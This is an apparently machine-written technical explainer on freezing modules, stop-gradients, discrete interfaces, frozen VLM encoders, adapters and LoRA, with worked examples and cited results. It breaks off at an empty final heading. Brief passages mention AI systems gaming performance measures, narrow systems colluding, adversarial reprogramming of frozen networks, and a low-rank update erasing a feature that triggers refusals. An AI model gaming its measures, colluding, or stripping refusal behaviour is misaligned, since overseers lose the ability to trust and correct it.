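# Enforcing module boundaries with frozen components, stop-gradients and fixed interfaces

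## What a module boundary blocks during training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training runs the network on examples and changes each weight a little to bring the output closer to the desired one. Many current systems consist of several modules, each with its own parameters, inputs and outputs. A robot controller, for example, may pair a large model that processes camera images and instructions with a smaller one that produces arm movements. The values that one module passes to another form the interface between them. By default, training treats the whole system as a single function, so an error at the final output changes weights in every module. Engineers can prevent this by freezing weights, by cutting the path that carries the error signal back, or by limiting what the interface can carry. These barriers give different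 guarantees, which are easy to confuse.

The reasons for wanting a barrier are partly practical. A fixed module can serve in many systems at once, and an engineer tracing a fault to one part needs that part to keep its function. A barrier may also protect skills that took a lot of training to acquire. In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the worry that error signals from a new, randomly initialized module will degrade a pretrained vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. The safety reasons are more ambitious. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay on supervising AI systems, argues that a system may be less prone to gaming its performance measures if people understand each component's role and have grounds to expect the component to fill it. Drexler's *Reframing superintelligence* (2019) describes general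 capability as the product of many task-focused services, with no need for a single all-purpose agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) allows that people might safely operate AI agents with a narrow enough range, but adds that narrow systems could collude. Arguments about components have a limit, since Spera (2026) proved in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two components can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone.

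### A system with two parameters

Two modules with one weight each are enough to show how the barriers differ. The upstream module multiplies its input x by a and passes on h = a·x. The downstream module multiplies h by b and returns y = b·h. Let x = 1, a = 2, b = 3 and the target output t = 10. The forward pass, which computes the output from the input, gives h = 2 and y = 6. The loss, which measures the error, is ½(y − t)² = ½(−4)² = 8.

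The gradient gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working back from the loss toward the input, multiplying slopes along the way. The slope of the loss with respect to y is y − t = −4. Since y = b·h, the gradient for b is −4·h = −8, and the signal that crosses the interface to h is −4·b = −12. Since h = a·x, the gradient for a is −12·x = −12. Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss.

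Joint training updates several modules on a loss whose gradient reaches all of them. A step of size 0.1 takes a to 3.2 and b to 3.8, so y becomes 12.16. This overshoots the target of 10 because each gradient is computed as if the other weight stayed fixed. Smaller steps would settle somewhere on the curve a·b = 10, but the loss determines only the product, so 2 and 5 do as well as 4 and 2.5. If h initially represented a length in meters, nothing in the loss would preserve that meaning. This is a small example of Ought's complaint that end-to-end training "messes with the meaning of the components".

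### Freezing a module

Training does not update frozen parameters. *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017), a tutorial for the widely used programming library PyTorch, shows the standard case, which is to freeze a pretrained image classifier, replace its last layer with a new one for ten labels, and train only that layer. The equivalent in the two-parameter system is to freeze a. The weight b then moves to 3.8 and y moves to 7.6, while h stays at 2.

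When b is frozen, the weight a still receives a gradient of −12, because that gradient is −4·b·x and b enters it as a constant. One step takes a to 3.2 and y to 9.6, and a second takes them to 3.32 and 9.96. The downstream module still multiplies its input by three, but its output has risen from 6 to almost 10 because training has changed that input, h, from 2 to 3.32. If h was a length in meters before training, freezing the module that uses it does not ensure that it remains one.

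In PyTorch, the result of an operation carries a gradient if any of its inputs needs one, so b·h stays on the backward path as long as a is trainable. Adapters, small sets of trainable parameters added to a frozen model, depend on the same rule, which lets the error signal travel back through frozen layers to the trainable parameters that feed them.

Freezing a module fixes its output for any given input but doesn't control which inputs it receives. This hardly matters for a module that multiplies by three, but it could matter a good deal for a large pretrained model, whose behavior on unusual inputs nobody has mapped.

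Even the guarantee about outputs depends on details of the software. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* distinguishes marking parameters as frozen from running a computation in "no-grad" mode. In no-grad mode the library records no operations for the backward pass, so an engineer who freezes b this way also stops gradients from reaching a through b. Neither setting stops updates that don't use gradients. Batch normalization layers, for example, rescale values with running averages of the data that passes through them, and they keep updating those averages unless the engineer switches them to evaluation mode. A module can therefore have every weight frozen and still compute a different function at the end of training.

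Setting a weight's gradient to zero does not reliably freeze it either. According to PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, still takes a step when a gradient is zero and skips the weight only when no gradient exists. With Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients, that step can change the weight. In an example from the forum thread *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*, a weight marked as frozen moves from −2.6148 to −3.1908 on a gradient of exactly zero, and stays fixed only after the gradient is deleted. The effect depends on earlier gradients, so it mainly affects modules that an engineer freezes partway through training.

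### Stopping the gradient at the interface

A stop-gradient passes values forward unchanged and passes no gradient back. The documentation for the JAX library gives the example of x² at x = 3, where adding a stop-gradient leaves the value at 9 but changes the gradient from 6 to 0. PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach* does the same thing, but the detached values share memory with the originals, so code that overwrites one also overwrites the other.

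With a stop-gradient at h, the forward pass still gives y = 6 and the loss is still 8. The gradient is −8 for b and zero for a. After one step b is 3.8, y is 7.6 and a is still 2, the same as when a was frozen. The two methods differ once a has a loss of its own. Suppose the upstream module also trains on ½(h − 1)², which pulls h toward 1. Its gradient for a is (2 − 1)·1 = 1, and a step moves a to 1.9, whereas a frozen a would stay at 2. The output is then 1.9 × 3.8 = 7.22, further from the target than 7.6, because the stop-gradient keeps the downstream loss from changing a but doesn't keep changes in a from affecting the input to b.

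Robotics relies on this arrangement. A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a VLM to output robot or vehicle actions, often through an action expert, a smaller module that produces continuous actions from the VLM's internal features. Hancock and colleagues call training coupled when the expert's loss also updates the VLM, and insulated when it does not. *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) explains why insulation makes the gradient from the expert's loss to the backbone exactly zero in a VLA with a 2-billion-parameter backbone (the large pretrained model to which the other modules attach) and a 300-million-parameter expert. At every layer, the expert receives the backbone's features only through a stop-gradient copy. By the chain rule, every term in the gradient for a backbone weight therefore includes the derivative of such a copy, which is zero. This also holds for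 weights in earlier layers, because they can affect the expert's loss only through these copies.

The backbone in *FineART* is trained with its own losses to predict the next subtask in words and to predict actions written as discrete tokens. Neither loss passes through a stop-gradient, so both keep training the backbone in full. The discrete tokens encode the same movements that the expert has to produce, so the backbone may keep adapting to robot actions even when it is insulated from the expert's loss. Hancock and colleagues also point out that training all of a model's weights on a narrow set of robot data can degrade pretrained abilities, whether or not the expert's gradient reaches the backbone.

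A stop-gradient between modules also does not prevent their losses from updating parts they share. *Learning without Global Backpropagation via Synergistic Information Distillation* (2025) splits a classifier into a chain of modules and gives each a local loss. This loss pulls the module's prediction toward the correct label and penalizes large departures from the prediction it received from the preceding module. A stop-gradient on the received prediction prevents the loss from updating the preceding module. But all the modules share one feature extractor, and every local loss updates it.

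Stopping gradients can also mean that training no longer descends a single loss, as ordinary training does. Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, formalize the stop-gradient by writing the loss with two copies of the parameters and differentiating with respect to only one. They note that the resulting updates may not be the gradient of any objective, and that training could in principle circle forever without progress.

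The updates in the two-parameter system do not come from a single objective. If they did, a's gradient would change with b at the same rate as b's gradient changes with a. The stop-gradient makes a's gradient independent of b, so the first rate is 0, while the second is 2abx² − tx = 12 − 10 = 2. The mismatch does no harm here because b does not influence a. Parameter a settles under its own loss, and b then descends to an ordinary minimum. With small steps, the parameters can circle only if each influences the other, which can happen when a model supplies its own training targets.

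### Rounding the interface

The kind of value an interface carries can also create a barrier. Suppose the upstream module must pass on a whole number, so that h is a·x after rounding. Then h is 2 when a = 2, and also for any other a between 1.5 and 2.5. A small change in a therefore changes nothing downstream, so the ordinary gradient for a is zero, while the gradient for b is still −8. *StableQAT* (2026), a paper on training networks that compute with low-precision numbers, states that rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere and no derivative at the points where it jumps. Unlike a stop-gradient, rounding also removes information in the forward pass, since 1.6 and 2.4 both become 2.

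Engineers often want that forward restriction without the backward one, so they use a straight-through estimator, which *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) credits to Bengio, Léonard and Courville. The estimator replaces the missing derivative with a substitute. In its simplest form, the backward pass ignores the rounding, so the weight a again receives a gradient of −12. With b frozen, one step moves a to 3.2, but h rounds to 3 and y reaches 9 instead of 9.6. *StableQAT* attributes biased and unstable updates to this kind of mismatch, especially at very low precision.

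A discrete interface blocks gradients unless training uses a gradient estimator. Even without gradients through the interface, a model that calls a separately trained tool can learn from reward to make better calls.

### Three senses of specialization

Saying that a barrier keeps a module "specialized" can mean three things. A module has a preserved function if it computes the same outputs from the same inputs as before. It is insulated from a loss if that loss cannot change it. It has a single role, which is specialization in the strict sense, if it does only one identifiable job.

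Freezing a module insulates it from every loss and preserves its function, provided that running averages and similar state are fixed too. A stop-gradient insulates a module only from losses on the far side of it, so other losses can still change the module's function. Neither method ensures that a module has a single role. A frozen large language model keeps all its abilities, including unintended ones, and a trainable module upstream may use any of them. A module can also keep a single role while its weights change. In one of Ought's examples, a question-answering system has separate networks for writing search queries, extracting relevant passages and condensing long answers, and each network trains on human demonstrations or feedback for its own step.

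A module's label on a diagram is weak evidence of what the module does. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has a representation network, a dynamics network and a prediction network. Ought observes that training optimized the three together for reward and mutual consistency, so the dynamics network need not capture anything a person would recognize as dynamics, even though it looks like a model of the game world. It only has to be useful when chained to the other two, just as a and b only have to multiply to 10.

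The safety arguments depend on each module having a single, understood role. The training methods preserve modules' functions and insulate them, but experiments are needed to show whether modules trained this way also tend to have a single role.

| Method | Weight change | Backward signal | Forward information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Freezing the downstream module (b) | Blocked in b, for every loss | Not blocked: a still receives −12 | Not blocked |
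| Freezing the upstream module (a) | Blocked in a, for every loss | Not blocked: it can pass through a to trainable parts further upstream | Not blocked |
| Adapter on a frozen model | Blocked in the original weights; the adapter's weights move | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Stop-gradient at h | Blocked in a for the downstream loss only; a's own losses still move it | Blocked at h | Not blocked |
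| Rounding h | Blocked in a for the downstream loss, unless a straight-through estimator is in use | Blocked at h, with the same exception | Reduced to whole numbers |
| Call to a separately trained tool | Blocked in the tool; the calling model can still train | Blocked at the call, though reward can still train the calling model | Reduced to what the call and the reply contain |

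## Frozen encoders and backbones

Freezing is a standard technique in building VLMs. A typical VLM has an encoder that turns an image into feature vectors, a connector that converts those vectors into a form the language model accepts, and a language model that writes the answer. The encoder and the language model have usually been trained separately beforehand, so whoever combines them must decide which weights to freeze during the new image-text training.

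### Which parts train at each stage

A language model receives text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The connector turns an image into vectors of the same length, which the language model processes as if they were text.

*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early system of this kind, called Frozen. It used a 7-billion-parameter language model trained only on web text, with its weights then fixed. A vision encoder, starting from random weights, turned each image into two vectors, from which the language model had to predict the image's caption. The gradient of the caption loss passed back through every layer of the frozen language model to the encoder, just as the signal of −12 passed back through the frozen b in the two-parameter system. About three million captioned images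 were enough to train the encoder.

In *Flamingo* (2022), DeepMind froze both a pretrained vision encoder and a language model, and inserted new trainable layers between the language model's layers. *BLIP-2* (2023) put all the trainable weights in a bridge between two frozen models, called the Q-Former. This is a small transformer (the type of network that most language models use) that condenses the image encoder's output into a short sequence of vectors. It trains for 250,000 steps with only the frozen image encoder attached, then for 80,000 more with the frozen language model attached too. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the same bridge works with different classes of language model after slight changes to how it is connected, which is much of the design's appeal.

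A common later recipe trains the connector first, then the connector and language model together, with the encoder frozen throughout. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader shift from freezing the encoder to updating it. A system can also combine a trained encoder with a frozen one. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google model that maps text, images, video and audio to vectors for search. Its vision encoder is trained, while its audio encoder stays bit-for-bit identical to the one in Google's Gemma 4 models.

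| Work | Stage | Image encoder | Connector | Language model or backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimpoukelli and colleagues | Captioning | Trains from random weights | Trains | Frozen |
| *Flamingo* | Image-text training | Frozen | Trains, with the inserted layers | Frozen |
| *BLIP-2* | First | Frozen | Q-Former trains | Not attached |
| *BLIP-2* | Second | Frozen | Q-Former and a linear projection train | Frozen |
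| Schechter Vera and colleagues | Text only | Not in use | Not in use | Trains |
| Schechter Vera and colleagues | Two multimodal stages | Trains (audio encoder frozen) | Trains | Trains |

### The same input gives the same output

Freezing a module preserves its function, so the language model in Frozen still responds to a text-only prompt exactly as it did before the vision encoder was added.

Freezing the text backbone can save money when a company adds image support to an embedding model it uses for search. The company keeps a database of vectors, one for each document, and these remain valid if the backbone is frozen. If the backbone changes, the company has to compute them all again. Schechter Vera and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but point out that methods now exist for translating vectors from one model's space to another's, and they chose to train their backbone.

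The guarantee covers only what is frozen. When new layers sit between frozen ones, as in *Flamingo*, each frozen layer still computes the same function, but the new layers alter its inputs. The language model as a whole can therefore behave differently even though its original weights are unchanged.

Frozen, by design, gives its language model unfamiliar inputs. The language model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so during its own training it received only the vectors for those tokens. The vision encoder can send it any vector of the right length, including many that are not near any token's vector, and the language model's training on text gives little assurance about how it will respond.

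### Steering a frozen model through its inputs

Frozen shows how much a model can do when only its inputs change. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the system answered 29.5% correctly with no examples in the prompt and 38.2% with four, although the language model's weights had not changed since it was trained on text. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also trained a version that was given only blacked-out images, and it scored 26.2% and 33.3%. The images therefore added three to five points, and most of the score came from the language model predicting likely answers without them.

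Another example is more relevant to module roles. When shown a picture of an airplane and asked who invented it, the system could name the Wright brothers. The captions in its training data had replaced proper names with general words such as "person", so this fact must have come from the language model's earlier training on text. An engineer who included the language model only to phrase captions would also have given the new encoder access to this knowledge.

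Prompt tuning produces a similar effect without images. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant placed a few trainable vectors in front of the text and adjusted them by backpropagation through a frozen language model, with a separate set for each task. Once models exceeded billions of parameters, this worked as well as training all the weights. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to such methods, puts parity at about 10 billion parameters. It also reports that results for the language model T5-large stop improving at 20 vectors, or about 20,000 trainable numbers (0.002% of the model's size). Freezing seems to restrict a large model's uses less than a small one's, because a large model can already do more and a short input is enough to select among its abilities.

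Security researchers treat the same possibility as an attack. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced attacks that make a trained network perform a task of the attacker's choosing. In the notation of *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022), the attacker leaves the network F unchanged and looks for a function h_in such that h_out(F(h_in(x))) approximates the new task G(x). The function h_in converts the new task's data into the kind of input F normally takes, and h_out translates F's output into an answer for the new task. Researchers have used this method to make networks trained on labeled photographs classify DNA sequences and the sentiment of sentences.

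These attacks need little access. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) reviews results in which the attacker controls only a small subset of pixels, or can only send queries and read the answers. When data for the new task are scarce, reprogramming can beat fine-tuning (further training of the network's own weights). Reprogramming usually fails on networks with random weights, so it probably relies on features the network learned in training.

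A trainable module upstream of a frozen one is in a better position than most of these attackers, because it controls the whole input and receives a gradient through the frozen model. Training can find a new use of the frozen model without anyone intending an attack. This is a reason to treat the two frozen modules in *BLIP-2* differently. The image encoder receives photographs, which no trainable module has produced, while the language model receives the vectors that the trainable Q-Former has learned to produce.

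### Frozen modules that change anyway

Implementation faults can break even the narrow guarantee that a frozen module stays unchanged. Batch-normalization averages can drift, which mainly affects convolutional image encoders because most transformers keep no such averages. In staged training, the optimizer may still store averages of a module's stage-one gradients when stage two begins, so it can keep changing the module's weights even when the new gradients are zero.

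Weight decay, a common setting, causes a slower drift. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, and an optimizer that takes a step on a zero gradient still applies it. This shrinkage compounds over a long run. Brown and colleagues train their 1.7-billion-parameter backbone with a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, which together remove 0.003% of each weight per step. One of their runs takes about 45,300 steps. At those settings, a module frozen only by zeroing its gradients would end the run with each weight at roughly a quarter of its original value. Leaving the module's parameters out of the optimizer prevents both this drift and the steps that come from stored gradients.

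A frozen module's output can change even when its trained weights stay the same or nearly the same. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, makes the output vary from one pass to the next unless the module is in evaluation mode. Numerical precision also has a slight effect on the output. The training code for *BLIP-2* converts the frozen models' weights to 16-bit formats, which rounds any that were stored more precisely. An engineer can catch all of these problems by comparing both the weights and the module's outputs on a fixed set of inputs before and after training.

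### What a frozen encoder costs

Published VLMs differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of freezing by comparing them. Brown and colleagues therefore trained every model from scratch on common data and gave each the same "lifetime compute", which covers all training stages, including any separate pretraining of the encoder. Their main comparison uses a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone, a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder and a budget of about 10²² arithmetic operations. They pretrained one encoder with MetaCLIP, which trains an encoder to match images with their captions, then froze it in one model and kept updating it along with the backbone in another. A third model's encoder started from random weights and was trained with the backbone from the first step.

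| Score (%) | Frozen MetaCLIP | Updated MetaCLIP | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual questions, average | 45.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 |
| General | 56.5 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Knowledge | 40.0 | 40.3 | 41.4 |
| Reading text and charts | 36.6 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Vision-centric | 48.8 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Text-only tests, average | 55.1 | 54.7 | 54.3 |

Freezing the encoder lowered scores on visual questions by two points compared with updating the same encoder, and by three and a half compared with training one from scratch. The gap was largest on questions that require reading text or charts, where the frozen encoder trailed by 3.7 and 6.8 points. It scored higher on text-only tests, but by less than one point, and scores within one point of the best count as level with it in the study's tables.

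A frozen encoder needs no backward pass, so Brown and colleagues count only a third of its normal training compute, which lets the frozen model train on slightly more data within the same compute budget. Their figures for a shorter run imply that the encoder uses about 5% of the compute, so freezing it would save a little over 3%. Despite the extra data, the frozen model did worse on images.

The setup also puts the frozen encoder at a disadvantage. The main training uses images of 224 by 224 pixels, but the final tuning before the visual tests uses 448 by 448, because reading needs fine detail. The encoder's table of patch positions has to be stretched to fit the larger grid. An updated encoder can adapt during that tuning, but a frozen one has to process images at a resolution it never trained on, which may account for part of the gap in reading. The study also tested freezing with only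 one pretraining method and one backbone size, so the two-point figure is best read as a single careful measurement.

The result for the encoder trained from scratch challenges the usual reason for freezing, which is to protect pretrained features, because the features in this experiment weren't valuable enough to need it. Object recognition accuracy also doesn't show which encoders are most useful in a VLM. Among the updated encoders, the one with the lowest recognition score before multimodal training (61.5%) had the highest average score on visual questions afterward (49.3%).

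A pretrained encoder helps much more when the training that follows is short. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) compared a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder with no encoder at all, using a 323-million-parameter language model and 40 billion training tokens. They measured accuracy on the digits in answers about documents, with and without the real image. The image raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the frozen encoder, but by only two to three points without it. A copy of the encoder with random weights did not help during its 8 billion tokens of training. The comparison by Brown and colleagues used a training budget equivalent to nearly 900 billion text tokens, which gave an untrained encoder far longer to catch up. Freezing a good encoder is therefore sensible for a small project, but it can limit results when there is enough compute and data to improve on the encoder.

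Schechter Vera and colleagues found a larger loss from freezing in a search model. They ran the same stage of multimodal training with the vision encoder either trainable or frozen. The overall score on a benchmark of image, video and document tasks was 52.27 with the trainable encoder and 48.18 with the frozen one. Freezing lowered scores by 5.75 points on images and 4.02 on video, but only 1.67 on visual documents. In the other study, by contrast, reading suffered most. The difference may arise because finding the right document requires less exact reading than quoting a number from a chart, or because the two encoders were pretrained differently, but neither experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

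Their comparison of released models gives a similar result on documents. A rival search model, jina-embeddings-v5-omni-nano, joins a frozen text backbone to frozen image and audio encoders. It scores 31.56 on images, against 57.28 for EmbeddingGemma 2, but it leads on visual documents (71.34 to 67.84) and multilingual text (65.52 to 61.36). The models also differ in size and training data, so the gaps do not measure the effect of freezing, but they show that a system with all of these parts frozen can be competitive at some tasks while doing badly at others.

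Freezing can also help the module being trained. *Better Together* (Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues, 2025) trained an image classifier with extra text about the same categories, without matching any text to a particular image. The images and the text each passed through their own encoder into a shared classifier. Freezing the 3-billion-parameter text encoder gave accuracy less than one point higher than training it, with 84.87% against 84.23% on a set of car models and 66.72% against 65.80% on a set of scenes. Training on images alone gave 79.45% and 66.20%, and the paper describes unfreezing as good for cars and slightly bad for scenes relative to that baseline. The text encoder is used only during training, not when the classifier labels an image, so adapting it could help less than adapting an encoder that has to supply the visual evidence.

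### When training the weights does more harm

Freezing the language model in Frozen improved its answers. When Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also trained the language model on the captioning data, accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 29.5% to 24.0% with no examples and from 38.2% to 29.2% with four. The updated model did worse with real images than the frozen model did with blacked-out ones. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of captioned data compared with the language model's original training text.

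Updating a language model does not necessarily damage it. Brown and colleagues added vision to a language model that had already trained on a trillion tokens of text. They let its weights change, but 70% of the new data was text, and every version stayed within a point of a text-only control on language tests. Mixing in the old kind of data can apparently protect old skills without freezing the weights, at least at this scale, although the experiment had no frozen language model for comparison.

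A more general argument for freezing is that it can improve accuracy on data unlike the training set. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning all of an image classifier's weights with "linear probing", which freezes the network and trains only a new last layer, the head. They tested both on ten datasets with a shift between training and test images. Fine-tuning was more accurate on images like those in training (85% versus 83%) but less accurate on the shifted images (59% versus 66%).

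A small example illustrates their explanation. Suppose the correct output is 20x₁ + 20x₂, and pretraining has produced the feature 3x₁ + 3x₂, which is right except for its scale. A head multiplies this feature by v. In the new training data x₂ is always 0, so only the first term can affect the loss. Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and finds v = 20/3, which gives the correct output for every input, including those with x₂ above 0.

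Fine-tuning changes the feature and the head together. If v starts at 0 and the steps are very small, the square of the feature's first coefficient and the square of v grow by the same amount. The coefficient rises from 3 to 5 while v rises from 0 to 4, so both squares grow by 16, and training stops because 4 × 5 = 20. The second coefficient never receives a gradient and stays at 3. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model now gives 4 × 3 = 12 instead of 20. The model fits the training data perfectly, but the head has adjusted to a feature that changed in only one direction. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks and show that stopping early does not avoid it.

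Their remedy is to freeze first and fine-tune afterwards. In the example, linear probing brings v to 20/3 and the training error to zero, so later fine-tuning does not move the feature. On the ten real datasets, this sequence beat ordinary fine-tuning by one point on familiar images and ten points on shifted ones, and it beat permanent freezing on both. The pretrained features moved 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning. The study is often a reason to freeze, but its best method unfreezes the pretrained features once the new head has been trained.

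Linear probing lost its advantage over plain fine-tuning when the pretrained features were of lower quality or the distribution shift was small. Frozen features may also lack what a new task needs, and in robot control a fully frozen VLM backbone can fail outright. The visual benchmarks on which freezing lowers performance do not isolate the kind of shift that Kumar and colleagues studied, so both sets of results can be right.

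Later work has complicated the advice to train the head first. In *Neural network task specialization via domain constraining*, Malashin and Ilyukhin (2025) started with a classifier for 1,000 categories and retrained it on subsets of them. Training a new head with all other layers frozen, and then fine-tuning, did worse than fine-tuning with a random head from the start. Keeping the part of the old head that already recognized the chosen categories and fine-tuning from there worked better, raising average accuracy on five subsets from 75.7% to 77.5%. They tested on familiar images rather than shifted ones, so this does not overturn the earlier finding. In both studies, the best method began fine-tuning with a head that already suited the pretrained features. Malashin and Ilyukhin also report that freezing particular layers can improve specialized versions of large object detectors, which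 suggests that developers can choose which layers to freeze within a module instead of freezing or training all of it.

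## Adapters and low-rank updates on a frozen model

The best-known ways to add trainable parameters inside a frozen model are bottleneck adapters, which insert small new layers, and LoRA, which adds a trainable correction to existing weight matrices.

### Bottleneck adapters

*Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) puts two adapters in every layer of BERT, a pretrained text model. One follows the layer's attention step, which combines information from different tokens, and the other follows its feedforward step, which processes each token separately. An adapter takes d numbers for each token, compresses them to m numbers, where m is smaller than d, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d numbers and adds these to the original d. Each adapter has 2md + d + m parameters. With d = 1,000 and m = 50, that is 101,050, about a tenth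 as many as in a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix.

The adapter's weights start near zero, so at first it passes on its input almost unchanged. Training sometimes failed when the starting weights were too far from zero.

On GLUE, a set of language tests, the adapters averaged 80.0 and full fine-tuning averaged 80.4. The adapters for each task added 3.6% to the model's parameter count, so nine tasks needed 1.3 times the parameters of one BERT, compared with nine times for separate fine-tuned copies. Each task has its own adapters and the shared weights stay frozen, so training on a new task can't reduce performance on earlier ones.

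The extra layers slow the model down because layers must run one after another. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) measured a slowdown of 21% to 30% when a version of the language model GPT-2 processed one short text at a time, and 2% to 3% when it processed 32 longer texts together.

### LoRA

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀, which has d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds the product of two smaller trainable matrices:

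W = W₀ + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands these to the size of the layer's output. The number r, called the rank, is usually far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so BA is zero and the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. Implementations usually multiply BA by a constant that sets the strength of the correction.

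A 4096 × 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 4096 × 16 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the full matrix.

Freezing the base weights saves a lot of memory because the optimizer no longer has to store running averages for them. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Each adapter took 35 megabytes when they used rank 4 and adapted only some of the matrices. At that size, a hundred adapted versions would fit in about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes.

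The saving in computation is much smaller. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), full fine-tuning of an N × N matrix needs about N² multiplications to compute the output, N² to pass the error signal back and N² to find the gradient for the weights. LoRA avoids only the last of these and adds 6Nr for its own matrices. For N = 4096 and r = 16, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning, even though it trains less than 1% of the parameters. Actual speed also depends on the software. Hu and colleagues saw a 25% speedup on GPT-3, but *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that standard implementations tended to train more slowly with LoRA than with full fine-tuning at a fixed batch size.

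### What removing the adapter restores

Standard LoRA leaves the base weights unchanged during training, so removing the adapter restores the original model. Some other designs need an extra step. Houlsby and colleagues also trained new normalization parameters for each task, so anyone removing their adapters has to restore the original normalization parameters too.

A design can also give up the guarantee on purpose. Apple's (2025) technical report on the models behind Apple Intelligence describes adapters that repair the damage from compressing a model's weights. For its server model, Apple moves the strongest components of each adapted weight matrix into the adapter, then compresses what is left. Removing the adapter therefore leaves the model without those components.

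Even in the standard case, the guarantee doesn't cover behavior with the adapter on. The layer then multiplies its input by W₀ + BA, and later layers receive altered inputs, as in *Flamingo*. If a product always runs with its adapter, its users never interact with the model that the guarantee protects. Safety tests of the base model don't carry over either. Apple's guide *Foundation Models adapter training* tells app developers to evaluate each adapter for safety as well as quality.

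### Low rank does not mean a small change

Rank limits how many independent directions an update can affect, but not how strongly it affects them. Suppose a layer passes on two features unchanged, so an input of (5, 7) gives (5, 7). A rank-one update can remove the first feature, making the output (0, 7). With larger numbers in B, the same kind of update could turn the 5 into −45. In a 4096 × 4096 matrix, a rank-one update could erase one feature and leave the other 4,095 directions unchanged. If later layers rely on that feature to trigger refusals of dangerous requests, the model's behavior would change greatly.

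Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA, even at rank 1, matched full fine-tuning on math problems in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers. The lab attributes this to how little information the training provides. Each attempt at a problem gives about one bit, whether the answer was right, so about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each give 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model in the experiment has 3 million parameters. In a larger experiment, both LoRA and full fine-tuning produced models that backtracked and checked their own work.

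*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) studied a simplified mathematical model of attention and found signs of a sharp transition between retaining and forgetting old behavior. The transition depended on the size of the low-rank update BA and the depth of the network. An engineer who wants a small change therefore has to limit the size of BA, not just its rank.

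### How much LoRA learns

Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the language model Llama-2-7B. They trained it on code or math, using either billions of tokens of ordinary text (continued pretraining) or a smaller set of questions and answers (instruction tuning). They tested the new skill with programming or grade-school math problems, and retention with questions about common sense and science.

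| Training data | New skill: LoRA | New skill: full fine-tuning | General tests: LoRA | General tests: full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code text, up to 20 billion tokens | 22.4 | 26.3 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Math text, up to 20 billion tokens | 20.3 | 29.3 | 61.6 | 61.3 |
| Code instructions, 73 million tokens | 49.8 | 49.7 | 50.9 | 41.4 |
| Math instructions, 103 million tokens | 63.4 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 55.9 |

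The scores are percentages. LoRA has rank 256, except in the general score after code instructions, where it has rank 64. Each skill score is the method's best, so a model's two scores may come from different points in training.

LoRA fell well short of full fine-tuning in continued pretraining. On code, full fine-tuning scored 21.8% after 4 billion tokens, about the same as LoRA after 20 billion. In instruction tuning, LoRA could match full fine-tuning, but only at a high rank. At the more typical ranks of 16 and 64, it scored 35.8% and 41.7% on code after four passes through the data. Biderman and colleagues found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning in continued pretraining on code had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings.

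Thinking Machines Lab reached a compatible conclusion with newer models and ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction and reasoning datasets, but fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. It also did worse at large batch sizes, regardless of rank, and when applied only to the attention matrices. Both studies suggest that LoRA with a high enough rank is suitable for instruction tuning but is unlikely to match full fine-tuning on datasets of pretraining size.

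### How much LoRA forgets

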